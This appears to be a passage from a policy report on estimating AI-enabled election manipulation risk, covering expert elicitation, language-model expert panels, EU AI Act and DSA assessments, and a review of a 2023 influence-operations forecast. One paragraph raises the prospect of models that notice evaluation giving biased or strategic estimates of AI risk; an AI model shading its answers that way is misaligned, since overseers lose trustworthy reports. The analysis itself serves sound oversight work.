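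In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the risk. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if it had a model that could only just complete a certain coding task. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that maps benchmark results to probabilities. The gap between the curve and the baseline is the uplift.

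Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It turns each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws one value for every quantity and calculates the risk. The analyst can then estimate, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

Simulation is useful because errors partly cancel. Suppose an estimate is the product of four quantities, each with a 90 per cent range from a third of its best guess to three times its best guess. Multiplying the four low ends gives 1/81 of the central estimate, and multiplying the four high ends gives 81 times the central estimate. But if the errors are independent, they will rarely all be in the same direction. With distributions that are symmetrical in ratios, 90 per cent of the simulated results would fall within a factor of 9 of the central estimate. The average result would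 be about 2.4 times the central estimate because a few very high results pull it up, so an official who planned for the central estimate would set aside too little.

The narrower range is wrong if the errors are correlated. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the values in a run from the same expert, so that one expert's consistently high estimates are used together. They leave out some other dependencies. For example, more attackers would probably try if success became more likely. They also warn that the method probably understates the total risk when a few enormous losses make up much of it, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

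### Trying the method on an election

Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyber offence. They believe it also suits harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice, because that too involves an actor taking a series of steps towards a measurable harm. They do not claim that it suits diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

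Consider a foreign agency whose AI agents pose as local people and talk privately to undecided voters in the month before a general election. Suppose two agencies each try this once. A campaign has a 30 per cent chance of escaping detection until polling day and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that enough voters reply. A successful campaign persuades 4,000 people to switch their vote. The expected harm is

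$$2 \times 1 \times (0.3 \times 0.5) \times 4{,}000 = 1{,}200 \text{ switched votes per election.}$$

The calculation is easy, but the unit of harm is a problem. In cyber offence the unit is money, and a loss of $2 million is roughly twice as bad as a loss of $1 million. The harm from switched votes, however, depends on where they are cast. If 1,200 switched votes were spread evenly over 600 constituencies, there would be two in each, and almost certainly no result would change. In a constituency where the leading candidate is 500 votes ahead, 251 switched votes are enough to change the winner. If the agents persuaded the leader's supporters to stay at home instead, they would need 501.

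The figure also leaves out people who vote as planned but no longer trust the count. An analyst could report switched votes, changed seats and lost trust separately. But an official comparing two defences might then have to decide how many voters who distrust the count are as bad as one changed seat, and no expert panel can settle that question.

The baseline, meaning the effect without AI, is harder to estimate for influence operations than for ransomware attacks. Analysts can look up what earlier ransomware victims paid. Investigators have recovered posts, follower counts and advertising bills from earlier influence operations, but nobody knows how many votes those operations changed. If experts agree that AI triples the effect, the estimate is 300 votes with a baseline of 100 and 3,000 with a baseline of 1,000.

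Measuring how much AI helps attackers will probably get harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that records of attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers use it routinely, and that researchers may have to measure uplift with recruited participants. The paper mainly covers cyber, biological and similar catastrophic risks, but the point applies to elections too. The EU's diplomatic service found AI in over a quarter of the incidents it recorded in 2025, and probably missed some.

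For the election scenario, researchers could ask volunteers to discuss a local issue with a stranger, who would be a person in half the conversations and an AI agent in the other half. They could then compare how much the volunteers in each group change their minds. This would give a baseline for persuasion among people who had agreed to talk, but it would not show how many voters answer an unexpected message.

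The indicators fail for a different reason. Murray and colleagues need tasks in order of difficulty, so that a model that solves a hard one can be expected to solve the easier ones. Hacking puzzles more or less fit this, but persuasion tasks don't, because a model that changes a pensioner's mind about immigration may fail to persuade a student worried about rent. They also exclude benchmarks marked by another AI system, since changing the marker makes old scores useless, and this rules out the cheapest way to grade thousands of persuasive messages. Cyber analysts also have MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take, but Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for harmful manipulation.

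The method works better on a narrower scenario, such as the chatbot that gives voters a false closing time. An analyst can count lost votes, the baseline is zero because votes couldn't be lost this way before chatbots existed, and a developer can measure how often the model repeats a planted claim. A gradual loss of trust in everything people read about elections looks much more like the diffuse harms that Murray and colleagues don't claim the method suits. Harmful manipulation includes both kinds of harm, so they are only partly right to believe that the method suits it.

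### Rankings and probabilities

When data are missing, people often cite surveys of expert opinion. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, for example, ranks misinformation and disinformation second among global risks over the next two years. The ranking is evidence that many well-informed people are worried, but it can't provide any of the numbers in a risk model.

A risk's rank depends on the other risks in the list. If respondents become more worried about a trade war, misinformation can drop a place even though nothing about it has changed. Respondents also judge a broad label, so one may be thinking of election deepfakes and another of vaccine rumours, which can spread without AI. The ranking also cannot be checked against later events.

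An elicited probability describes a particular event. For example, an expert might give a 10 per cent chance that wrong answers from chatbots will cause at least 1,000 people to lose their vote at the next general election. Someone who disagrees can ask how the expert arrived at 10 per cent. Because the event is clearly defined, researchers can also look for evidence after the election, although the lost votes would be difficult to count.

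The best-known way to get such estimates from experts is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. A variant called IDEA, which Murray and colleagues use, lets the experts discuss their first estimates before privately making a second set. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

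These procedures are slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A study of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. SaferAI's method requires up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model. An election authority that began such a study when a new AI model came out might not finish until after the campaign.

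The results can also depend heavily on which experts take part. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI models of different ability. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, although both panels started from the same baseline of 25 per cent.

### Language models as expert panels

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. In their procedure, five copies of a model play specialists with different backgrounds, and a sixth acts as the facilitator. The panel can finish quickly, and an analyst can rerun it whenever the evidence changes.

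The researchers could not check the panel's estimates against real attacks, so they tested it on benchmark results instead. They gave the panel a group of AI agents' scores on a hacking benchmark and had it predict one score they had left out. Across three benchmarks, predictions from panels made from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual scores and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that the panels had been using prior information about particular AI systems.

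However, this is easier than answering most questions in a risk model. The panel had a table of closely related results, and the missing number already existed. Nobody has such a table for, for example, the share of undecided voters who will reply to a stranger's message.

The simulated panels also agreed with human experts on many questions. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from those of one human panel, much closer than the two human panels were to each other. The other human panel may have been more accurate, however, so this agreement does not show that GPT-5.1 was right. In a study of ransomware, the simulated panels tracked human estimates of probabilities well but diverged on the number of attackers and the number of attempts. An election model needs these two quantities to estimate how often agencies will try.

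One disagreement came from a badly worded question. The briefing for the ransomware study stated that 30 per cent of victims pay and that paying victims hand over $550,000. Asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6 per cent of the human median. With a human panel, the organisers might not have found the mistake until after the session. An election authority could use a simulated panel in the same way to find badly worded questions before it pays any experts.

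A simulated panel is a poor guide to uncertainty. In the benchmark tests, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. In the ransomware study, the five specialists added little independent judgement. Experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after reading the summary, while changing the model made a difference of 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards.

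Statisticians can express this as an effective number of experts. If $n$ experts are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.9, five simulated experts are worth about 1.09 independent ones, and fifty are worth about 1.11. Adding more personas is almost useless. An analyst would do better to use models from several companies, although these learn from much of the same text and probably share some mistakes.

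Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a language model estimating the danger of language models is judging systems like itself. As models become more aware of when people are evaluating them, their estimates could become biased or even strategic. Jackson and colleagues still recommend using simulated experts alongside human ones, because so few people understand both AI and the relevant field. They also note that policymakers may distrust a machine's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's. That distrust would matter a good deal in a contested election, where the losing party would be unlikely to accept an official risk assessment from a chatbot.

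### Checking a model before the harm happens

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can test models of catastrophic AI risks the way insurers test flood models, by comparing them with decades of records, because the purpose of the AI risk models is to prevent the events that would test them. The workshop had no complete answer to this problem, but some of its partial answers are useful for elections.

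Sensitivity analysis means changing one estimate at a time to see how much the result changes. In the example of the private conversations, if the chance of escaping detection could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected harm ranges from 800 to 1,600 switched votes. If a successful campaign could change anywhere from 100 to 40,000 votes, the expected harm ranges from 30 to 12,000. The authority should therefore spend its research money on persuasion, and needs only a rough figure for detection.

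Analysts can also build several models and check whether they support the same decision. Two teams might estimate the harm from false chatbot answers at 200 and 5,000 lost votes. If both find that making chatbots check official sources prevents more harm than changing search rankings, the authority can choose the source checks without knowing which estimate is right. The teams' agreement is weaker evidence if they copied the same assumptions.

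More detail doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Any two estimates in a model may be connected, so a model with five estimates has ten possible connections and a model with ten has 45. Most analysts assume there are none. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could justify very detailed models and thought simpler ones might be more reliable.

Election analysts have an advantage over people who study engineered pandemics because elections happen often. They can test single steps, such as how long platforms take to remove a network or how often chatbots repeat a planted claim, and correct their estimates before the next vote. Only the last step, the effect of exposure on votes, remains almost impossible to check.

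### Dark speculation

All these techniques start from a scenario that somebody has already thought of. Workshop participants noted that many current models therefore give something like a lower bound on risk. Carpenter and colleagues propose correcting for this with "dark speculation", which pairs scenario writers with a separate team of insurance underwriters.

Possible events can be divided into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each new story adds to the imagined events. The agency that runs the process publishes the story with the underwriters' figures and a revised estimate of the total risk.

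Carpenter and colleagues calculate what an analyst misses by not doing this. Let $\lambda$ be how often an event is expected to happen, $\xi$ the average loss, and $\pi$ the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. On average, the analyst underestimates the expected loss by

$$(1 - \pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

Suppose a new kind of operation would happen in one election in 20 and cause the loss of 10,000 votes each time, so the true expected loss is 500 votes per election. An analyst with a 30 per cent chance of thinking of the operation would, on average, leave 350 of those votes out of the estimate.

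This assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the loss estimates, since there is no real catastrophe to check them against. These errors cancel out over many stories, but a bias shared by the underwriters would not. If a vivid story leads them to put the frequency three times too high, they will report 1,500 votes instead of 500, an error larger than the 350 that the unimaginative analyst missed. Carpenter and colleagues would reply that the process can also calm people down, because underwriters may give a frightening but far-fetched story a very low probability. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers should help, as they have no reason to defend the plot.

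The scenarios must also describe different events. If an agency writes ten scenarios about versions of the same fake video and adds up the losses, it counts one risk ten times. This is a danger for elections, because many of the obvious scenarios involve a convincing forgery shortly before polling day. The agency could reduce the double counting by defining each event by the harm to voters and treating the various forgeries as different ways of causing that harm.

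The American terrorism-insurance exercise with the Atlanta car bomb provides little evidence that underwriters can estimate the probability of something that has never happened, because insurers don't have to say how likely the bomb is. They only estimate the losses, which is familiar work because they know which buildings and workers they have insured, whereas nobody holds a policy on an election result. An authority that wanted to try dark speculation would have to recruit its own underwriters, perhaps from among election officials, platform investigators and experienced forecasters, and give them a reason to be accurate. It could tie part of their pay to their accuracy on questions that the next campaign will answer, such as whether a platform will remove a network of AI agents that had been talking to voters.

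## Risk assessments by AI providers under European law

The company that builds a new model knows more about it than an election authority does, even if the authority recruits its own forecasters. Two European laws make large AI companies do part of the risk analysis themselves. The AI Act requires a company to assess its model, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to assess an online service. OpenAI has had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and its main DSA duties for ChatGPT begin in January 2027.

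### Assessing a model

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Their developers must find and reduce risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act gives little detail about how to do this, so Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that regulators would presume that signatories comply with the Act, but according to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

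A company that has signed the Code starts with two lists of risks. The first is fixed and has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company compiles the second list itself from broad types, such as risks to public health or to society as a whole. The Code's examples for this list include risks to democratic processes and risks from false content.

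For each risk, the company writes scenarios in which its model could cause the harm, and collects evidence about them. This evidence can come from incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and surveys, so the assessment may draw on most of the methods described so far. The company then tests the model, traces the steps from the model to the harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is.

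The company has a lot of freedom in how it assesses risks. Its scenarios only have to be "appropriate" in number and detail. Its estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", or a percentage and a sum in euros, which would require something like SaferAI's method.

Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has defined itself. For the four fixed risks, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, for instance because a model may improve after the tests. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before release. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

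For the first year, the AI Office could do little about a poor assessment. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that didn't sign the Code.

The AI Office also meets signatories to discuss how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, on 17 July 2026 they discussed how evidence of real-world use could complement pre-release tests. Such evidence is particularly useful for assessing manipulation risks, because a company can test in advance whether its model persuades volunteers, but can only learn from real-world use whether anyone is using the model to pose as voters.

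### Which harms count as manipulation

Under the Code, a model poses a risk of harmful manipulation if it could help someone strategically distort what people believe or how they act. The targets have to be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and the manipulator may persuade them, deceive them or tailor messages to each person. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

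AI agents that pose as local people and talk to voters for weeks fit this definition well, but a small operation might not. A company could argue that 2,000 undecided voters in a marginal constituency are not a large population, and that ordinary voters are not high-stakes decision-makers.

The definition doesn't cover unintentional errors, such as a chatbot giving a made-up voter-registration deadline, because nobody has planned to distort anyone's beliefs. The company could put the error on its second list, since the Code names false content as a possible risk and a tendency to "hallucinate" as a possible cause. However, a risk on that list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models make such errors too, probably more often, so the company could decide that it doesn't have to analyse this risk any further.

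The case where a foreign agency plants a false closing time on a fake news site is harder to classify. The agency is acting strategically and may want to reach a large population. But it doesn't use the model to write anything or talk to anyone, and the chatbot repeats the claim because its search found the fake site. A company could reasonably say that its model enabled the deception, or that the search system did.

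### Persuasion in company frameworks

Before the Code, AI companies had written their own safety frameworks, which differed widely in how they treated persuasion. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle it through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in its October 2024 policy because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

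As signatories of the Code, all three companies need tiers for harmful manipulation. Their public frameworks may omit them, because the full versions go to the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce a risk. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell how strict the tiers are.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published ratings that sorted models into three zones: green for routine release, yellow for release with stronger safeguards, and red for a halt. It put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. In a February 2026 update, it tested how well newer models persuade other language models.

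A test of this kind is inexpensive and easy to repeat with each new model, but it is weak evidence about voters, because a language model has no party loyalty to overcome and no friends who will later disagree with it. Under the Code, evaluators are asked to show that their results hold outside the test. For persuasion between models, they could run the same conversations with human volunteers and check whether the models that are most persuasive to other models are also most persuasive to people.

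A company can set a lenient tier even when its test is good. Suppose a trained human persuades 4 in 100 of the people they talk to, and a model persuades 5 in 100. If the company has set its tier at 6 in 100, it can report that the model falls below the tier. But an agency with enough staff for 10,000 conversations would persuade 400 people, while one that ran a million AI conversations would persuade 50,000. That is 125 times as many people, although the model's score is only a quarter higher than the human's. The Code allows but doesn't require companies to add risk estimates to their tiers, which would take the number of conversations into account.

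### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess a list of systemic risks once a year, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. As the European Ombudsman explains, an independent auditor must also check each year whether the provider meets its obligations.

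On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has four months to comply and must do so "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it responds to prompts and can also search the web.

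Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Many conversations with ChatGPT don't involve a search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. The legal scholar Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies rules written for ordinary search engines.

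OpenAI does not seem to have published a DSA assessment of ChatGPT by early December 2026, and it was not required to. Google first assessed its services in 2023, and the first set of public reports came out in November 2024. With a similar delay, the first public report on ChatGPT would come out in 2028, after the French presidential election due in April 2027. The Commission can ask for the assessment much earlier, but an election authority that wants to use it in 2027 would probably need the Commission or OpenAI to share it.

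### A model in one law and a service in the other

A company can miss a harm in both of its assessments if each team assumes the other is handling it. The table applies the two laws to cases from the election question. Some of the answers are open to dispute because neither law has been applied to chatbots long enough to settle them.

| Case | Assessment of the model under the AI Act | Assessment of the service under the DSA |
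|---|---|---|
| A foreign agency builds agents on an OpenAI model and messages voters on a social network | Fits harmful manipulation | Probably a matter for the social network, if it is large enough |
| ChatGPT searches the web and repeats a false closing time from a fake news site | Unclear | Covered, because search results and the choice of sources are part of the service |
| ChatGPT invents a registration deadline without searching | Outside manipulation, and perhaps not systemic | Depends on whether chat counts as a related system |
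| An agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers | The developer should assess this before release, if the model is above the threshold | Only the platforms that carry the posts have anything to assess |
| People read AI summaries and stop visiting news sites | Probably outside | Covered as a risk to media pluralism |

A company also needs to measure different things for the model and the service. To test the model, evaluators can give it a false article and record how often it repeats the claim. To test the service, they also need to know how often the search finds that article and whether users see a link to the official page. The Code says companies should consider other software that people are likely to combine with the model, so a careful signatory would test both. It could then use the same scenario in its two assessments and avoid repeating much of the work.

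The Commission may clarify how the laws interact. On 4 December 2026 it opened an evaluation of the DSA that covers how the act works alongside other EU laws, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). It aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

### What search engines have written so far

Google's and Microsoft's search engines already have AI features and have been through several rounds of DSA assessments, so their reports are the best guide to what OpenAI might produce. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) uses 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm. Google estimates how severe and probable each harm would be without safeguards, then how well prepared the company is for it. The result is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards.

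Google's risk assessment has about one page on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Google says hallucinations are "very rare" because the summaries draw on its normal ranking systems and stay close to the content of good web pages. The page does not include an error rate. "Very rare" could describe one false summary in 1,000 or one in 100,000. If people saw 100 million summaries about an election, the first rate would mean 100,000 false answers and the second 1,000.

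Elsewhere in the report, Google states that a warning shown to people searching for child abuse images cut follow-up searches of that kind by 15 per cent. A comparable figure for elections might be the share of voting questions for which the summary agrees with the official source.

The evidence on elections and news is also mostly about ordinary search results. Google cites a study of results for candidates in the 2018 US elections, a 2021 comparison of conspiracy websites in five search engines, and a 2022 study of how varied the sources were. All three predate AI Overviews. They may show that Google ranks links well, which helps the AI summaries because they depend on the rankings. But a summary can combine two accurate pages into a false statement, and a study of links would not reveal this.

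Microsoft reports that its assessments of Bing, which has generative AI features, rate the residual risk to civic discourse and elections as "Low". This rating alone is hard to check because it could mean that errors are infrequent, that few people see them, or that Microsoft expects people not to believe them. In 2024 the Commission was already concerned enough to demand internal documents about Bing. According to EUbusiness, it wanted to examine the risks of hallucinations, the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

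*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that companies now consider generative AI when they assess every kind of harm, whereas most had treated it as an emerging threat a year before. Google, for instance, added risks related to unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But Bing, TikTok and several others changed how they score risks, so readers can't easily tell whether a lower score in 2026 means a safer service.

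### The case against self-assessment

A company that assesses itself has an interest in finding that its product is safe enough to sell. CSET objects that signatories of the Code choose their own level of acceptable risk, although it sees some protection in the rule that they must set their tiers in advance. This protection is fairly weak, because a company must settle its first framework at least two weeks before release but can change it later if it records and justifies the change. A company could therefore raise a tier when it already has a good idea of how its next model performs. It would have to show the change to the AI Office, though, which may discourage obvious cases.

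Vague scenarios can also weaken the tests. The Code requires evaluators to draw out the model's capabilities at least as fully as the attackers in the scenario could. If the attacker is a lone amateur typing prompts into a chat window, evaluators can test the model in roughly that way, but if it is a state agency that retrains the model on thousands of successful conversations with voters, they have to try something similar. If the scenario mentions only "malicious actors", the company can decide for itself how thoroughly to test.

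A company can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it shows that the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Models released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even though nobody assessed them under the Code, provided the company knows them well and has no good reason to think them unsafe. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't raise the risk. Most frontier models therefore can't qualify for this exemption, but perhaps a small, cheap model that an operator could use to write a million posts could.

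Companies can also leave products or functions out of a DSA assessment. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X published three annual risk assessment reports without assessing its chatbot Grok. She argues that Grok is part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. If the Commission accepts this argument, OpenAI will find it harder to leave ChatGPT's ordinary chat function out of its own assessment.

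Two civil-society groups, Liberties and EPD, graded the reports that companies published in late 2025. Their *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) rates Google's work "weak" on how its own design might harm civic discourse and on whether outsiders can check its safeguards. The groups complain that companies blame "bad actors" for most risks and rarely examine their own ranking systems. The grades are the groups' own judgements, based on standards they wrote, but their complaint that baseline figures are missing is easy to confirm for AI Overviews.

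### What audits and data access can correct

Auditors sometimes contradict the companies they audit. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but its auditor found that it had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough. Auditors can also recommend changes to the risk assessment itself. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) includes recommendations on how Google carries out its assessment.

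However, Scott and Jahangir found that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating, because the auditors could not see all of the evidence. Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of the online shop Shein for this reason. If the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT and elections, the audit might therefore contain little information on that subject, even if it was regulators' main concern, and the public would have to wait for the Commission's findings.

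Data access could help more, because researchers choose their own questions. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can use publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to investigate whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also request the sources behind ChatGPT's answers to questions about voting, with users' personal details removed.

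Researchers could also test a claim that false answers are "very rare" without internal data. If they put 3,000 independent voting questions to a chatbot and found no false answers, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate for such questions was below 1 in 1,000. The sample would need to include data voids, such as polling stations in small towns. The test would not show how many voters ask such questions, which researchers could learn only from OpenAI's records, or how many act on the answers.

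Under the Code, outside evaluators can get access to a model with its safeguards reduced, and a company normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Reduced safeguards help evaluators test for manipulation, since an ordinary user who asks for deceptive messages may only learn that the model refuses. But the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and the AI Office receives much more of the evidence than the public does.

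These checks only help if outsiders have the time and money to use them. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes the DSA's sobering record in recent Romanian, German and Polish elections, and stresses that the system depends on input from researchers and civil society. An election authority could supply the correct answers to several thousand questions about polling places, dates and identity rules. Researchers could then check a chatbot's answers during a campaign instead of a year later.

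### The American alternative

NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI covers more information harms than the Code's definition of manipulation, but it is voluntary. Its list of 12 risks includes information integrity and confabulation, its term for false output that a model presents confidently. The invented registration deadline is an example of confabulation, and a campaign of fake voters falls under information integrity. Neither requires a capability that only the most advanced models have.

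The guidance suggests actions for each risk, and an organisation can adopt the ones it finds useful. The organisation doesn't have to set a threshold, hire an auditor or delay a release. A company could therefore follow the guidance closely, find a serious problem with its model's answers about voting, and release the model anyway without telling anyone.

NIST's broader list would still be useful in Europe. A signatory could go through the 12 risks when it compiles its own list under the Code, and record why it considered any of them not systemic. These written reasons would make it much easier for the AI Office to question a company that left out, for example, false answers about elections.

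## A 2023 expert forecast checked against later evidence

The assessments that European law requires are too recent to check against later events, but an older study can be checked. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) set out seven ways language models might change propaganda. The researchers came from Georgetown University's CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of social media. In October 2021 they held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. They published their conclusions in January 2023 and did not present them as the workshop's consensus.

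### Seven predictions

The forecast uses a framework by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which divides an influence operation into actors (the people behind it), behaviour (how they deceive, for example with automated accounts) and content (the message). Analysts treat the three separately because one can be genuine when the others are not, as when fake accounts spread a true news story.

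| Part | Predicted change | Reason given in 2023 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Propaganda costs less to write | Not testable |
| Actors | Hired firms matter more | Firms that automate writing gain an advantage | Partly borne out |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow in scale | Automated writing is easier to expand | Partly borne out |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics become cheaper | Models take over laborious work, such as testing messages on several platforms | Borne out |
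| Behaviour | New tactics appear | Models can hold personal conversations in real time | Partly borne out |
| Content | Messages become more persuasive | Models write better than propagandists who don't know the target's language or culture | Partly borne out |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Operators no longer have to copy and paste the same text | Not testable |

The forecast is hard to score because it gives no dates or probabilities, and most of its claims are about what "may" or "could" happen, which can hardly turn out false. In places Goldstein and colleagues were firmer, writing that they believed models would improve content, cut costs, increase scale and attract more political actors. The verdicts in the table are based on that firmer wording. The researchers expressed high confidence only in a weaker claim, that language models would be useful for influence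 operations, and they were clearly right about that.

They also limited the forecast to text. Many operations since then have used AI-generated cartoons, faces and voices, so a rise in overall AI use supports the predictions only indirectly.

### The chain and the critical unknowns

Goldstein and colleagues organised possible defences around four things a propagandist needs in sequence: a model that can write realistic text, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that comes to believe it. Governments could control the chips used to build models, AI companies could restrict who uses them, platforms could demand proof that an account holder is a real person, and schools could teach media literacy.

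The first two stages are no longer much of an obstacle for operators, because anyone can download a model only months behind the best. Distribution and belief are now the difficult stages. Threat reports mostly show how widely an operation's posts spread, while experiments measure what people believe after a researcher has shown them the message.

The forecast also included five critical unknowns. One was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become publicly available. OpenAI answered this by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, before the report came out. Another was which useful abilities would emerge by accident from ordinary research. In 2022 models could barely sustain a long dialogue, and Goldstein and colleagues did not know whether models would learn to persuade people through one. General-purpose models now do this well.

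They also asked whether governments or industries would develop norms against AI propaganda. AI companies ban covert operations and close accounts that break the rules, but states don't seem to have agreed on any such rules. Another question was how much propagandists would invest in AI, which is still hard for outsiders to tell. The last was whether a model built for propaganda would work better than a general one, which the persuasion experiments partly answer.

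### Actors, scale and cost

To test whether there are more propagandists, researchers would need the number of separate operators active each year, which nobody publishes. The EU's diplomatic service counts incidents rather than operators, and IPIE found no known source for almost half of the cases it collected from 2024. Goldstein and colleagues did show that one person could do a lot alone. A researcher had trained a model on messages from the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on healthcare in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. These cases show that newcomers can enter easily, but they don't show that many have done so. Most of the operators in recent threat reports are familiar contractors and state-aligned networks, though the companies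 that write the reports may be less interested in covering amateurs.

The evidence on hired firms is better. A private Chinese contractor was probably behind the data-centre campaign, and Ohlberg showed that such firms need help with foreign languages, which AI can give. But their industry was growing well before ChatGPT, and Goldstein and colleagues noted that politicians were already turning to hired firms for reasons unrelated to AI. Hired firms clearly matter, but it is unknown how much of their importance is due to language models.

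The EU's figures give mixed evidence on scale. AI's share of incidents rose sharply in 2025, but the total number of incidents hardly grew. Campaigns could still have grown, because an incident can contain one post or thousands. Graphika's researchers found that AI had made production faster and larger. The most likely interpretation is that operators who use AI produce more material, without a comparable rise in the number of deceptive actions that investigators record.

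The prediction that tactics would become cheaper has the strongest support. Operators have used ChatGPT to write comments, automate logins and draft reports to their superiors. Musser's estimates show why this would save money even if staff threw away most of a model's drafts. Contractors with a budget presumably wouldn't keep using a tool that wasted their time. The general claim was right, although the published cases don't include the forecast's own example, testing the same message on several platforms.

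### Agent-run personas and other new tactics

The main new tactic in the forecast was the personal chatbot, which would talk to its targets one at a time. Its modern form is a network of fake personas run by AI agents, which decide whom to answer and what to say without a person approving each message. Few people have documented such a network, though many have warned about them.

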